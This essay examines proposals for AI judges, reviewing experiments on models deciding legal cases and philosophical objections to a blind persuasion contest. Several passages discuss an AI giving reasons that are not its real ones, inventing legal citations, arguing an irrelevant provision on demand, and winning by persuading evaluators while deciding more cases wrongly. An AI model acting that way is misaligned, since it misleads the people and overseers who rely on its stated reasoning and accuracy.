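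The two researchers followed this with *Silicon Formalism*, which tested GPT-5 against 61 federal judges. As Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, the case involved a passenger injured in a car accident while riding with a friend, and the judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule might apply the law of the place of the accident, whereas a standard might apply the law of the place most closely connected to the dispute. GPT-5 was right every time. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago account of Posner's lecture.

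On a simple accuracy test, the model won both contests. But in the introduction to *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more accurately made it a better judge or a worse one. Law students in the original war crimes experiment made decisions that closely matched the model's, yet most people would agree that students are not qualified to be judges. Posner and Saran conclude that whether the model is a better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

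Posner added in his lecture that models learn from published opinions, which present decisions as the product of rules. He calls this the "official story" of law and thinks that experience and social context also shape what judges do. A model could therefore reproduce the official story faithfully without accounting for these other influences.

The comparison with students is weaker than it looks. People may object to student judges because students lack experience and authority, not because they apply precedent strictly. The experiments could measure how much sympathy influenced judges, but not whether it should have. In the deposit case, suppose the landlord sent his list on day 31 because he had been in hospital. A judge who lets him keep the money is mistaken if the statute allows no excuses, but a model that only counts the days is mistaken if courts may excuse a short delay for good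 reason. Before testers can write the answer sheet, they have to decide which facts the law allows a judge to consider.

### Predictability

Kieffaber thinks a textualist has no such difficulty. Textualists hold that judges should apply the words of a statute, not the purposes or moral aims behind it. They defend this on several grounds, including democracy and legitimacy, but Kieffaber argues that all of these come down to predictability, because people can read a law before they act but can't read legislators' minds. A citizen could tell his imaginary "Judge.AI" what she planned to do, and it would give exactly the ruling it would later make if the state prosecuted her. Since no human court can offer that, he concludes that a textualist has to welcome the machine, and that anyone who objects on moral grounds has given up textualism.

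Judging success by whether citizens can know every ruling beforehand has a practical advantage over the other measures, because testers can apply this standard to hard cases. They could ask the system the text message question 1,000 times in different words and count how often it gave the same answer. Current language models may well do badly. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman 2026) cites Jonathan Choi's argument that the models' judgments are highly sensitive to how a question is phrased. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* says that models fail an "ordinary reader" test because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. Accuracy tests need the same repetition, since a single correct answer may be luck.

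Predictability is not enough, though, because a program that always ruled for the landlord would be perfectly predictable. Kieffaber can exclude such a program because he stipulates in his hypothetical that Judge.AI interprets words with perfect accuracy, and he tells readers to assume that it works. An acceptance test can't rest on that assumption, because its purpose is to find out whether the system works.

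Textualists also disagree about what words mean. Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. Barrett thought a sensible reader would find this unauthorised. In a survey that Hasday cites, only 8% of non-lawyers thought the babysitter had broken the instruction. A machine could give either answer every time, so a textualist could not use predictability to decide which machine to choose.

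### When no answer key exists

Volokh's objection about hard cases resembles one that Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) raise in *Generative Misinterpretation* about using language models to interpret legal texts. They argue that no experiment can show that a model's readings are correct, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

Arbel and Hoffman found a way to test contract interpretation against a known answer. They took real, signed contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, usually one that specified what would happen if some event occurred. They then described such an event and asked readers to predict the missing term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did barely better, and experienced lawyers reached 59%. Language models that saw only the rest of the contract were right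 88% of the time. The models also did well when Arbel and Hoffman hid terms in more than 100 other contracts.

This counters the claim that nobody can ever grade interpretation, because the researchers could check the models' answers against a term the parties had written. A court asked to fill a gap in a contract would ordinarily have no such term to check. Arbel and Hoffman infer that models could also recover many terms that parties never wrote but might have agreed on. That is a further step, since parties sometimes leave a gap because they could not agree. Extending the result to the text message statute is a larger step still. The legislators of 1974 wrote no clause about text messages for a model to recover, and a judge who has to develop the law is doing more than reconstructing what someone wrote.

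The same experiment offers some evidence on whether accuracy in easy cases justifies trust in hard ones. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. Anyone who had tested them only on normal contracts would have badly overestimated their accuracy on unusual ones. Yet the models still beat every human group on the unusual contracts. That comparison matters for Volokh's inference about fact-finding, which requires the AI only to do as well as human judges.

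Even so, the inference from easy cases to hard ones is safer for facts than for law. When nobody can prove whether the landlord posted his list, the AI is still doing the task it did in the test, only with less evidence. Deciding whether a text message counts as written notice, when nobody has settled the question, is a different task. An AI that counts 49 days correctly has shown that it can apply a deadline, but this gives little reason to expect it to choose wisely between two defensible readings of a statute. A poor record on easy cases is more informative, because an AI that miscounts days or cites repealed statutes should not be deciding hard cases either, however good its opinions sound.

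A court could also avoid relying on the inference by using AI judges only where the answer is settled. Hasday suggests an arrangement modelled on baseball's challenge system, in which a human umpire makes the call and a team can appeal to a machine. A human judge would decide every case first, and the loser could appeal to an AI judge. If the AI upheld the ruling, the party who appealed would pay the other side's legal fees, so it would make sense to appeal only when the human judge had clearly made a mistake. The AI would have to leave human rulings alone in hard cases. Testers could check that beforehand by giving it cases on which competent lawyers are known to disagree and counting how often it reversed the judge.

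## The case that persuasive output cannot replace a judge's own reasoning

Accuracy tests and the persuasion test both measure what an AI judge produces. Several critics think no test of output could qualify an AI to judge, because how a judge reaches a decision and who the judge is should also matter in a legal system. Volokh's general answer is that a judge's oath, integrity and sense of responsibility are means to results that people consider fair, sound and affordable, so an AI that gets better results without them is good enough. His argument works much better against some of the critics' objections than others, because only some are about results.

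### Following a rule and agreeing with it

*Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* (Kerr and Mathen, 2014) raised the problem five years before Volokh's article. In its story, captors ambush the US Chief Justice during a visit to London and leave him badly injured at a hospital, where surgeons cut him open and discover that he is human only on the surface. The real Roberts has led the Supreme Court since 2005, so the robot would have spent years writing opinions that lawyers accepted as a judge's. That is about as much success as any blind contest could show, but it doesn't settle whether the robot was ever fit to be a judge.

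Kerr and Mathen accept that an AI may be able to carry out a judge's duties, but they think judging requires following rules. On their account, which they take from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, nobody learns a rule just by studying its words. People learn what it requires by living among others who apply it and react when someone applies it wrongly. They must also treat the rule as a reason to act, as a driver does when she stops because the light is red. A pedestrian who predicts that cars will stop is not following the rule in this sense. An AI has not grown up among people who live under the law, so Kerr and Mathen find it hard to imagine one as a true participant in this practice, and its rulings might agree with the rules without the AI following them.

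Volokh replies that "rule-following is as rule-following does" and imagines two AI judges. Judge Hal is programmed with the rules of law and instructions for applying them and reconciling conflicts between them. Judge Robby works in a radically different way, perhaps by generating millions of possible opinions and screening them with an algorithm that compares each one to the binding precedents. Volokh chose this design because it looks so unlike rule-following, and he has no reason to think it would be a good one. If Robby still wins the contest, the evaluators have found its opinions more consistent with the rules than Hal's or the average human judge's, and Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. If Hal wins, Volokh would credit its opinions and still not care that it uses rules internally.

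Kerr and Mathen could accept all of this, since they never claimed that Robby's opinions would read badly. Volokh doesn't show that Robby follows rules, only that he wouldn't mind if Robby didn't. But even he has a reason to mind, because any set of test cases leaves some situations out. Perhaps no case in the contest involved a landlord whose thirty-day deadline fell on a public holiday. Evaluators can trust a human judge to handle that sensibly, partly because she learned how deadlines work in the same way they did. They have less reason to trust Robby, whose good record might depend on something that fails on holidays. A larger and more varied contest would reduce this risk but not remove it.

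The moral part of the objection is harder to restate in terms of results. Kerr and Mathen regard justifying a ruling as a moral act that requires the judge to belong to the community whose disputes she decides. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also opposes AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), but rejects this argument, pointing out that colonial judges were outsiders too. Colonial judges show that an outsider can judge, though few people would consider colonial courts a good model. A commercial arbitrator from a neutral country is a better example, because the parties often want someone who belongs to neither side's community.

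### Sincerity

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, warn that a justification written by an AI judge need not explain what the algorithm actually did. Volokh agrees. He says he deliberately doesn't require an AI judge to explain why it reached a result, only to give reasons supporting it. The real process might be a series of mathematical transformations that mean nothing to a human reader.

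Volokh's first defence is that human judges, too, often react first and then offer explanations they hope will persuade, without being sure why they believed a witness or used their discretion as they did. His second is that an AI has no "real views", so it can be neither sincere nor insincere. People rightly condemn a judge who rules to please voters so that he will be re-elected, but an AI has no career to advance and, as far as Volokh can foresee, no friends to help.

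The second defence is hard to reconcile with Volokh's own design. He condemns a judge who chooses a result because it will persuade voters, but his AI would choose a result because it will persuade evaluators. He could answer that voters reward what they like, whereas evaluators report what they think the law requires. The distinction is fair, but it makes the AI's integrity depend entirely on the evaluators' integrity.

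Sincere reasons are also useful apart from what they reveal about the judge's character. Suppose an AI rules that a text message counts as notice and says this is because the tenant read it, when the deciding factor was actually the landlord's tidy paperwork. Another landlord, relying on the opinion, makes sure his tenants read their messages but keeps poor records, and loses. Sincerity can also improve the decision itself, because a judge who has to write down her real reasons sometimes finds them unconvincing and changes her mind. Volokh's program partly substitutes for this by drafting an opinion for each side before choosing.

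Volokh can accommodate these concerns because they are about results. Testers could change a fact an opinion relies on and see whether the ruling changes, and researchers have begun to test whether models' stated reasons are the real ones. But even good results on these tests would not satisfy a critic who thinks an AI cannot decide for legal reasons at all.

### The syntax monster

One such critic, Ebrahimi Afrouzi, imagines two creatures that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write in any given case. The first is a Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that makes its predictions from the position of every particle in the universe. The second is a "syntax monster" that makes them from statistical patterns in existing texts, including the parties' briefs. People then make both creatures judges.

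The Martian or the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can truthfully say only that, given how the particles were arranged, a human judge's printer would have produced this order. The monster can say only that certain characters tend to appear in certain patterns. Neither answer offers any reason why Tom ought to pay, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks he could reasonably leave "with a chuckle" and not pay.

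The argument has three premises:

1. Human judges can easily base decisions at least partly on normative reasons, such as a rule or a precedent, and often do.
2. A legal decision with no normative basis at all is undesirable.
3. An AI's decisions have no normative basis, because however advanced it becomes, it only uses correlations to predict what humans would regard as correct.

AI judges are therefore undesirable in a way that human judges need not be. Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets the standard very low. A judge who applies rules mechanically meets it, and so does a tyrant who decides on a whim, because even a whim is an answer to Tom's question, though a bad one. He objects to AI judges even while allowing that an AI might be conscious, understand what it writes and never make a mistake. He notes that the philosopher John Tasioulas has made a similar criticism, but only of AI judges that use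 machine learning.

Volokh's AI would give Tom a full opinion with legal reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that those reasons had nothing to do with the decision. A bystander could write an equally good justification for an unexplained order, but that justification would have played no part in making the order. He seriously considers whether society should accept this in return for fast, cheap and accurate justice, but rejects the idea mainly because in many cases nobody knows the right outcome beforehand. In those cases, the outcome is right partly because a defensible process produced it, and courts can defend their present process on the ground that it decides cases based on reasons.

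This is a serious problem for Volokh, who prefers persuasion to correctness partly because people disagree about what is correct. If the text message case has no right answer independent of the court, the court's process can't just be a way to find one. Volokh could reply that the contest is itself a defensible process, since trusted experts choose the judge. That would justify appointing the AI, but it wouldn't explain why the tenant lost, which is what she wants to know.

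The third premise is the weakest. Judge Hal orders the landlord to pay because 49 days is more than 30, which seems to be the kind of mechanical rule-following that meets the standard. Ebrahimi Afrouzi limits his argument to data-driven systems, so it applies much more clearly to Robby than to Hal. Language models are data-driven too, but it isn't obvious that they only predict text. If changing the statute's deadline to 60 days reliably changed a model's ruling, it would be hard to argue that the rule played no part in the ruling.

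Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers a similar argument about people, whose decisions also come from physical processes in the brain. He answers that normative reasoning happens in conscious thought, a higher level that cannot be reduced to brain activity, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of its circuits. A defender of AI judges could claim that the machine has a higher level too. To rule that out, Ebrahimi Afrouzi needs a disputed view about minds and machines, even though he says he assumes nothing about how brains work.

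He admits that juries pose a powerful objection, because they decide serious cases without giving reasons. He could reply that juries only find facts, for which statistical reasoning is good enough, but then he might have to accept AI jurors. Otherwise, he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries. The argument also applies to some existing practices. He says judges in many jurisdictions copy payment orders straight from software, and he thinks lawyers should challenge these orders.

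Ebrahimi Afrouzi blames court backlogs on governments that choose to underfund the courts, so he denies that people must pick between backlogs and AI judges. But a tenant who can't afford to sue to recover $1,800 this year may still face that choice, whoever is to blame.

### Answering for a decision

A human judge swears an oath and signs her rulings, so the public knows whom to blame for a bad one. Volokh grants that neither fear of divine judgment nor a sense of honour would move an AI. Programming and testing, rather than an oath, would make it treat rich and poor alike. He hesitates only over the word "faithfully" in the American judicial oath, because its root refers to moral commitment as well as results.

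In a footnote, Volokh calls his approach a form of utilitarianism because he asks which kind of judging gives people the results they want. But he says the evaluators need not be utilitarians. A panel of Kantians, who judge acts by duty rather than consequences, could pick the AI whose rulings best matched their principles, just as a philosophy department of Kantians could search efficiently for the best Kantian to hire.

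The comparison shows that evaluators can hold any theory about which rulings are right. It doesn't address the objection of a Kantian who believes that the state owes a convicted person a judgment that somebody takes responsibility for, because anonymous opinions can't show whether anybody does. Here Volokh assumes that people should value opinions only for their results, which his critic denies.

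He could reply, more practically, that litigants get only a written opinion and perhaps an appeal from a human judge, and that an AI court could offer both. By his own account, most judges decline to tell journalists, lawyers or academics why they decided particular cases as they did. But an AI court would have no judge whom the public could shame or remove for a lazy or corrupt ruling. A legal system could instead hold the developers or the officials who adopted the program responsible, but none of them would have considered the tenant's case.

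### Changing places with the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment, a principle they call "role-reversibility". By this standard, a legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be the defendant, and this makes the verdict an act of self-rule. They don't claim that the jury arose for this reason, but they think role-reversibility explains some of its core features and is among the best reasons to keep it.

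An AI cannot go to prison or lose a deposit, so even a perfect record of persuasive opinions would not meet the requirement of role-reversibility. Volokh's way of arguing suggests asking what role-reversibility achieves. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues that it is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end might be to restrain human judges, who might write rules that favour people like themselves if they could never face those rules. An AI with no interests may not need that check, so role-reversibility could be necessary only for human judges.

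Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, defend the requirement even if machines become better than people by every utilitarian measure. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that no one can automate mercy, even in principle. If they are right, an AI cannot achieve at least one of the purposes of role-reversibility. Whether they are right depends on whether mercy is a kind of result, such as a lighter sentence, or something that only a person can show.

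### Compassionate judgments and compassionate judges

Volokh introduces the demand for compassion with "The Lawyer's Waltz", which the Russian songwriter Yuliy Kim wrote in 1968 in honour of two lawyers who had defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The lawyer in the song looks at the judges, who have grey hair and families, and thinks they should be ashamed not to understand people like themselves. Volokh expects this demand to lead many people to oppose AI judges, because they want humans to decide about human lives.

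Volokh replies that the contest's organisers could ask evaluators which decisions are the wisest and most compassionate, as well as the most legally correct, with each evaluator using her own idea of compassion. In his view, an AI that won would be delivering compassionate judgments, whether or not anyone would call it a compassionate judge. He compares it to a program that translates poetry, whose lack of emotions shouldn't matter if the translations move their readers.

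The contest is a good reply to critics who fear that AI judges would be harsh, because it could show whether they are. The fear has some basis, since sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) treats experienced judges' departures from strict law as an essential part of judging, and suggests that humans keep control of cases that call for more than legal rules. Evaluators who agreed with that view could mark a harsh AI down, and it would fail the contest.

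The reply is weaker against Henderson and Brennan-Marquez. Two defendants could each have six months taken off their sentences for different reasons. A judge who could picture herself in the first defendant's position decided to spare him, while a program shortened the second defendant's sentence because it predicted that evaluators would approve of leniency. Both spend the same time in prison, but someone who thinks only the first received mercy is talking about how the judge regarded him, which a blind panel can't score.

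Re and Solow-Niederman raise a more practical version of the problem. A judge who expresses sympathy for the losing side or respect for its argument can help the loser accept the result, but perhaps only if the loser believes she means it. The evaluators would read such a passage without knowing who wrote it, whereas the losing party would know that it came from an AI.

Volokh acknowledges that some people believe human dignity requires other humans to hear their claims. If the public refuses to accept AI judges, he says, that may be reason enough not to have them, even if the refusal is irrational. But he expects attitudes to soften, as they did towards in vitro fertilisation, which 26% of Americans approved of in a 1969 poll and 60% in 1978. He is treating dignity as a question of public opinion, but people might get used to AI judges and stop objecting even if the objection was sound.

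### How AI judges could change what people value

Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI judging to change people's standards. They distinguish two ideals. Under "equitable justice", as a review in Jotwell explains, judges look at each case individually and apply the law with some recognised discretion. Under "codified justice", they routinely apply standard procedures to the facts. Because AI judges would be efficient and at least look impartial, they would encourage people to prefer codified justice, and that preference would increase support for more AI judges. Re and Solow-Niederman think the effect would be greatest in criminal cases and appeals, where people now care most about discretion. They acknowledge that codified justice is older than AI and give federal sentencing as a precedent.

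The landlord who sent his list on day 31 because he had been in hospital shows how this might happen. Today, many people would want a judge at least to consider his excuse. After ten years of instant rulings based only on the deadline, they might see any exception as favouritism.

Re and Solow-Niederman suggest that AI judges might not adapt when society changes. Volokh answers that new evaluators could bring current values to each rerun of the contest, and that influential human judges often hold on to the values they grew up with. Re and Solow-Niederman also expect companies that sell AI judges to advertise the failings of human ones, which could damage trust in the courts. Volokh thinks that airing those failings would do more good than harm, and Re and Solow-Niederman acknowledge that the courts may not deserve all the trust they have. Volokh also says that if an AI can't soften a rule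 when applying it strictly would be unjust, it will fail the contest and courts shouldn't use it.

But the contest can reveal that failing only if the evaluators still consider it a failing. If AI judging changes what lawyers value, it will also change what later evaluators value, and an AI that never excuses a late landlord may persuade more of them in each contest. Its score would rise even though its opinions had not improved. Organisers could check for this by asking each new panel to rate some opinions from earlier contests. Different ratings would show that standards had moved, but the organisers would still have to decide whether the new standards were better.

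## How close AI systems have come to passing the test

As of October 2026, there was no known published trial in which experts read whole opinions by an AI and by human judges, without knowing which was which, and reported whether they agreed with the results. Each existing trial lacks at least one of those conditions, and their findings vary widely. In one, law professors preferred the AI's work three times out of four, and in another, an examining committee failed every AI-written judgment it read.

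### Law professors comparing answers

ThePrint's *Law professors prefer AI over colleagues' answers 75% of the time* (2026) reports on a study led by Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School and released on 27 May 2026. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions. They then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or a large language model had written each one. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of the human ones, according to Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*.

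In Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), expert evaluators clearly favored the AI's answers over the professors', since an equally good AI would have won only half the comparisons. But the questions were the kind students ask, and answering a student is a much smaller job than deciding a dispute between two parties who have each filed evidence and argument. A professor can also prefer the clearer of two answers while disagreeing with both. The study therefore shows that a model can beat experts at legal explanation, which is only part of what an opinion has to do.

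Asking for a preference can be more reliable than asking for a score. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey of research on grading, describes an experiment in which practising attorneys assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. The attorneys recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely recovered it when they gave points against a list of criteria. This finding is a problem for Volokh's argument, because the measure that best fits it asks about each opinion separately. That measure may still be more reliable than awarding points, though, because saying whether one agrees with a result is simpler.

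Organisers of a real contest could borrow the design of *BenGER* (2026), a German project. For each of 15 legal problems, it collects one solution by a human, one by a human working with AI and one by a language model. Three blind reviewers assess each solution. However, the project uses these reviews mainly to check whether an LLM grader could replace a human reviewer, and the human baseline in its results table consists of that grader's marks.

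### The Polish exam for adjudicators

An experiment in Poland came much closer to a judge's work. The country's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must draft a judgment as part of an exam. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues gave the 2025 exam to three models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. The models took the exam after the human candidates did, with the same time limits, and the researchers submitted each model's first output without corrections. The models could search statutes and past rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

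In the multiple-choice part, GPT-4.1 got 74% of the 50 questions right and Bielik got 70%. Claude ran out of time after 30 questions and got 20 of them right. The examiners were unimpressed because they thought a person with access to all the statutes would have had a perfect score.

The models did much worse on the written part. Candidates need 50 points out of 100 to pass, and the committee gave GPT-4.1 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. All three judgments also contained fundamental errors that would have disqualified them whatever their score. None earned any of the 30 points for using the right legal provisions. Claude cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant or misapplied past rulings and analysed a problem that the facts did not raise.

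Karp and colleagues still thought GPT-4.1's text was nearly indistinguishable from a professional's, and they report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the committee. The committee changed its mind after reading them more closely. Evaluators in a contest with 110 opinions might not read each one that closely, so organisers would have to give them enough time and access to the sources.

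The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. It gave GPT-4.1 88 points, Claude 90 and Bielik 85, with each score including 28 out of 30 for legal provisions. All three models would have passed comfortably on these marks.

The Polish exam committee gave little weight to who won the case and focused on whether the candidate applied the right law. It considered Claude's ruling largely correct but badly reasoned. Volokh counts any agreement with the result as persuasion, so an AI could fail the exam and still do reasonably well in his contest.

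The committee almost certainly knew that it was marking AI work, because it did so separately from the official exam. Such knowledge can greatly affect an assessment. In the experiment behind *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students assessed the correctness of documents labelled as human or AI work. They favoured the document labelled as human in 35 comparisons, the one labelled as AI in 7, and neither in 33. Prejudice could have lowered the Polish models' scores for style or clarity, but it can't explain the articles that Claude invented.

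The examiners' comments, as the paper reports them, also contradict each other. They criticise GPT-4.1 for naming a panel of several members when the case required one, and Claude for naming one member when it required three. The mistake may be the committee's or the researchers', and it wouldn't change the result for either model, but it is a reminder that someone should check expert marking too.

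### Competing for a place on a law review

American law students can win a place as an editor of a law review, a student-run academic journal, through a "write-on" competition. For *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) entered an AI in these competitions in summer 2025. Six of the top 30 law reviews agreed to take part, and five supplied scores. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model for every exam except one, for which they used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired o3. The law reviews marked the AI's entries alongside the students' entries, blind where they could.

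At four of the five law reviews, the AI scored below every successful candidate, and at the fifth it beat one of them. Among all applicants, it ranked close to the middle at two schools (131st of 291 and 44th of 85), but 133rd of 157 at a third and last of 119 at a fourth. On Volokh's approach, the AI should be compared with the average successful candidate, and it scored well below that average at all five reviews.

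This result is very weak evidence about persuasion, however. The exams tested how well candidates format citations according to the *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages that specifies details such as when to italicize a comma. An error of that kind would not change the mind of a reader who agrees with an opinion. The experiment is more relevant to whether an AI can follow detailed rules exactly, as the judge in the deposit case must do when a statute sets a 30-day limit.

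### A judge and an advocate test AI on their own cases

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, tested AI on a voting-rights case with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) explains that he published his own decision on the claims before he asked the software for a draft. He used Merlin, a document-search tool that ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

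He first asked for a legal opinion on one claim, that a restriction on paid canvassing around postal ballots violated the right to free speech. The tool produced 12 pages, only two or three of them relevant. It also discussed other parts of the election law and parties no longer in the case. It did apply the same legal standard as Rodriguez, but he suspected that it had picked the plaintiffs' standard only because they had filed more briefs, which would not be a valid reason for a judge to choose it.

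In his second request, the judge asked only for findings of fact and gave detailed instructions. He called the results impressive, but he had told the software to provide conclusions "showing how" the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech. He had therefore already decided the main factual question, and the software only had to find the supporting testimony.

Rodriguez also compared the tool with his staff. Merlin took seconds to summarise what several witnesses said about how voters in Texas can vote from their cars. He had asked an intern to cover just one witness on one day, and he thought the intern's narrower summary would have been more useful in an opinion. Another judge, Schlegel, describes a law clerk who noticed that a case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. Schlegel's AI tool had missed this because he had asked it about something else. A contest could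 test for this by including some cases with a decisive problem that neither party mentions.

In *Automating oral argument*, Adam Unikowsky had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions that Supreme Court justices had asked him, so his own performance served as a human baseline. He published recordings of both arguments and left readers to decide which was better. He thought some of the model's answers were unusually clever and included arguments he had missed. He left out a couple of the justices' questions because they made no sense after the model's answers. The justices had been responding to Unikowsky, so the model never faced a follow-up question about a weakness in its own argument.

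Unikowsky also asked the model for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition and has nothing to do with the case, supported his client. The model resisted at first but gave three fluent reasons when he insisted, and he thought no lawyer could have done better on the spot. The ability to make an irrelevant provision sound relevant is useful in an advocate but alarming in a judge, because evaluators would have to notice that the provision was irrelevant.

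No trial met all the conditions of the persuasion test:

| Trial | Blind? | Expert evaluators? | Human baseline? | Measured agreement with a result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law professors (Stanford) | Yes | Yes | Yes, other professors' answers | No, only which answer they preferred |
| Polish exam (Karp and colleagues) | Almost certainly not | Yes | Only the pass mark | No, mostly the use of law and facts |
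| Write-on competitions (Dahl and Martínez) | Where feasible | Law review editors | Yes, student candidates | No, mainly citation format |
| Draft findings (Rodriguez) | No | One, the judge himself | His own decision and an intern's summary | No |
| Supreme Court argument (Unikowsky) | No | One, the advocate himself | Yes, his own argument | No |

### Older models

Most of these trials used models that are well out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Rodriguez used, came out in June 2024, and the two commercial models in the Polish exam date from spring 2025. Their failures are weak evidence about how a model from late 2026 would handle the same case file. Successes in older trials are stronger evidence about newer models, since developers rarely release a new model that is worse at explaining the law.

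Newer models have not overcome every weakness. Dahl and Martínez also tested six models from 2026 on a large set of citation exercises, giving them all the information they needed. On average, the models got 42.6% of the citations completely right, and the best, Claude Opus 5, got 51.3%. These figures are for the models' standard mode, but letting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reason before answering raised its score only from 42.2% to 47.5%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released newer models.

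Average accuracy rose far more, to 75%, when the models only had to identify the parts of each citation and an ordinary computer program applied the formatting rules. An AI judge could work the same way, with a program that counts the days in the landlord's case and a language model that writes the opinion. Testing language models alone may therefore underestimate what a complete system could do, at least where the rules are precise enough to program.

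### Persuading the public and persuading judges

The evidence that AI can persuade is stronger outside law. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. These results would come close to settling the matter if the only question were whether an AI can get people to agree with it more often than skilled humans can.

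Retired judges are a different audience from the public. Someone deciding whether to give to a charity usually has no file to check and no obligation to hear the other side. A judge who reads an opinion about the deposit can look up the statute and ask what the landlord's lawyer would say. If Volokh is right, she is also practised at resisting trained persuaders. But she reads quickly and trusts familiar legal forms, which a language model reproduces very well. An AI's success at persuading the public doesn't show which of these habits would matter more.

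*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) suggests that experts and the public can disagree widely about AI fiction, and that training the models further might close the gap. In its experiment, 28 trained writers competed with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers and 131 lay readers then compared the passages blind. The lay readers consistently preferred the AI's writing, often because it flowed well or was easier to follow. The experts preferred the human passages 82.7% of the time when the models had received only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained models on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI's version 62% of the time.

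Legal experts should have a firmer basis for judgment than literary experts, because they can check an opinion against the law. But the fiction result makes it risky to assume that a panel unpersuaded by today's general-purpose models would also be unpersuaded by a model trained on thousands of good opinions.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, launched in November 2025, is the closest thing to an AI judge in use. It does most of what Volokh's AI judge would do in a case without live witnesses, up to drafting a proposed award with citations to the record (*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*).

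Little public information is available about how experts vetted the system. The law firm Troutman says that developers refined it with examples labelled by experts, but this doesn't establish how good the drafts are. The association's president, Bridget Mary McCormack, says that cases in early testing finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but those figures don't measure the quality of the drafts either. No blind comparison between the system's drafts and human arbitrators' awards appears to be public.

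McCormack says the human arbitrator who issues each award is responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies in the draft, and that the award remains the arbitrator's own. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the idea is "to let the AI lead" while the human's role is to "review and validate" its output. These accounts are compatible in principle, but an arbitrator who thinks of the award as her own may start from the evidence, while one who thinks of her job as validation may start from the draft.

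In one respect, the arrangement is closer to the persuasion test than any of the trials, because an expert must accept and sign the result. But she knows an AI wrote the draft, she has no human draft to compare it with, and she sees the AI's answer before reaching her own. Rodriguez warns that a judge in this position can become "anchored" to what the software proposes.

The association could find out how much the human review adds by having its drafts and final awards compared blind, as in Volokh's comparison of edited and unedited briefs. It could use past cases whose parties consent. For a human baseline, it would also have to pay other arbitrators to decide the same cases from the documents alone.

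## Whether persuading legal experts tracks getting the law right

Even a trial that met every condition of the persuasion test would measure only what evaluators believe about the law, and they can be wrong. Easy cases have an answer key, so the test's requirements can be worked out exactly: correct opinions must persuade evaluators more often than wrong ones, and by about the same margin for human and AI authors. If errors reduce the persuasiveness of AI opinions less than that of human opinions, the AI can win the contest while deciding more cases wrongly.

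### How a less accurate AI could win

Suppose a human judge and an AI decide the same easy cases, with these results:

| | Human judge | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right result | 90% | 80% |
| Persuades evaluators when right | 85% | 90% |
| Persuades evaluators when wrong | 30% | 60% |
| Persuades evaluators overall | 79.5% | 84% |

Suppose a human judge decides 90% of cases correctly and an AI decides 80% correctly. Legal experts accept 85% of the human judge's correct opinions and 30% of the wrong ones, and they accept 90% of the AI's correct opinions and 60% of its wrong ones. The human judge's overall acceptance rate is then 79.5% (76.5% from correct opinions and 3% from wrong ones), and the AI's is 84% (72% from correct opinions and 12% from wrong ones). The AI passes the persuasion test although it makes twice as many mistakes, and in 100 opinions by each, the experts would accept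 about twelve wrong rulings from the AI and three from the human judge.

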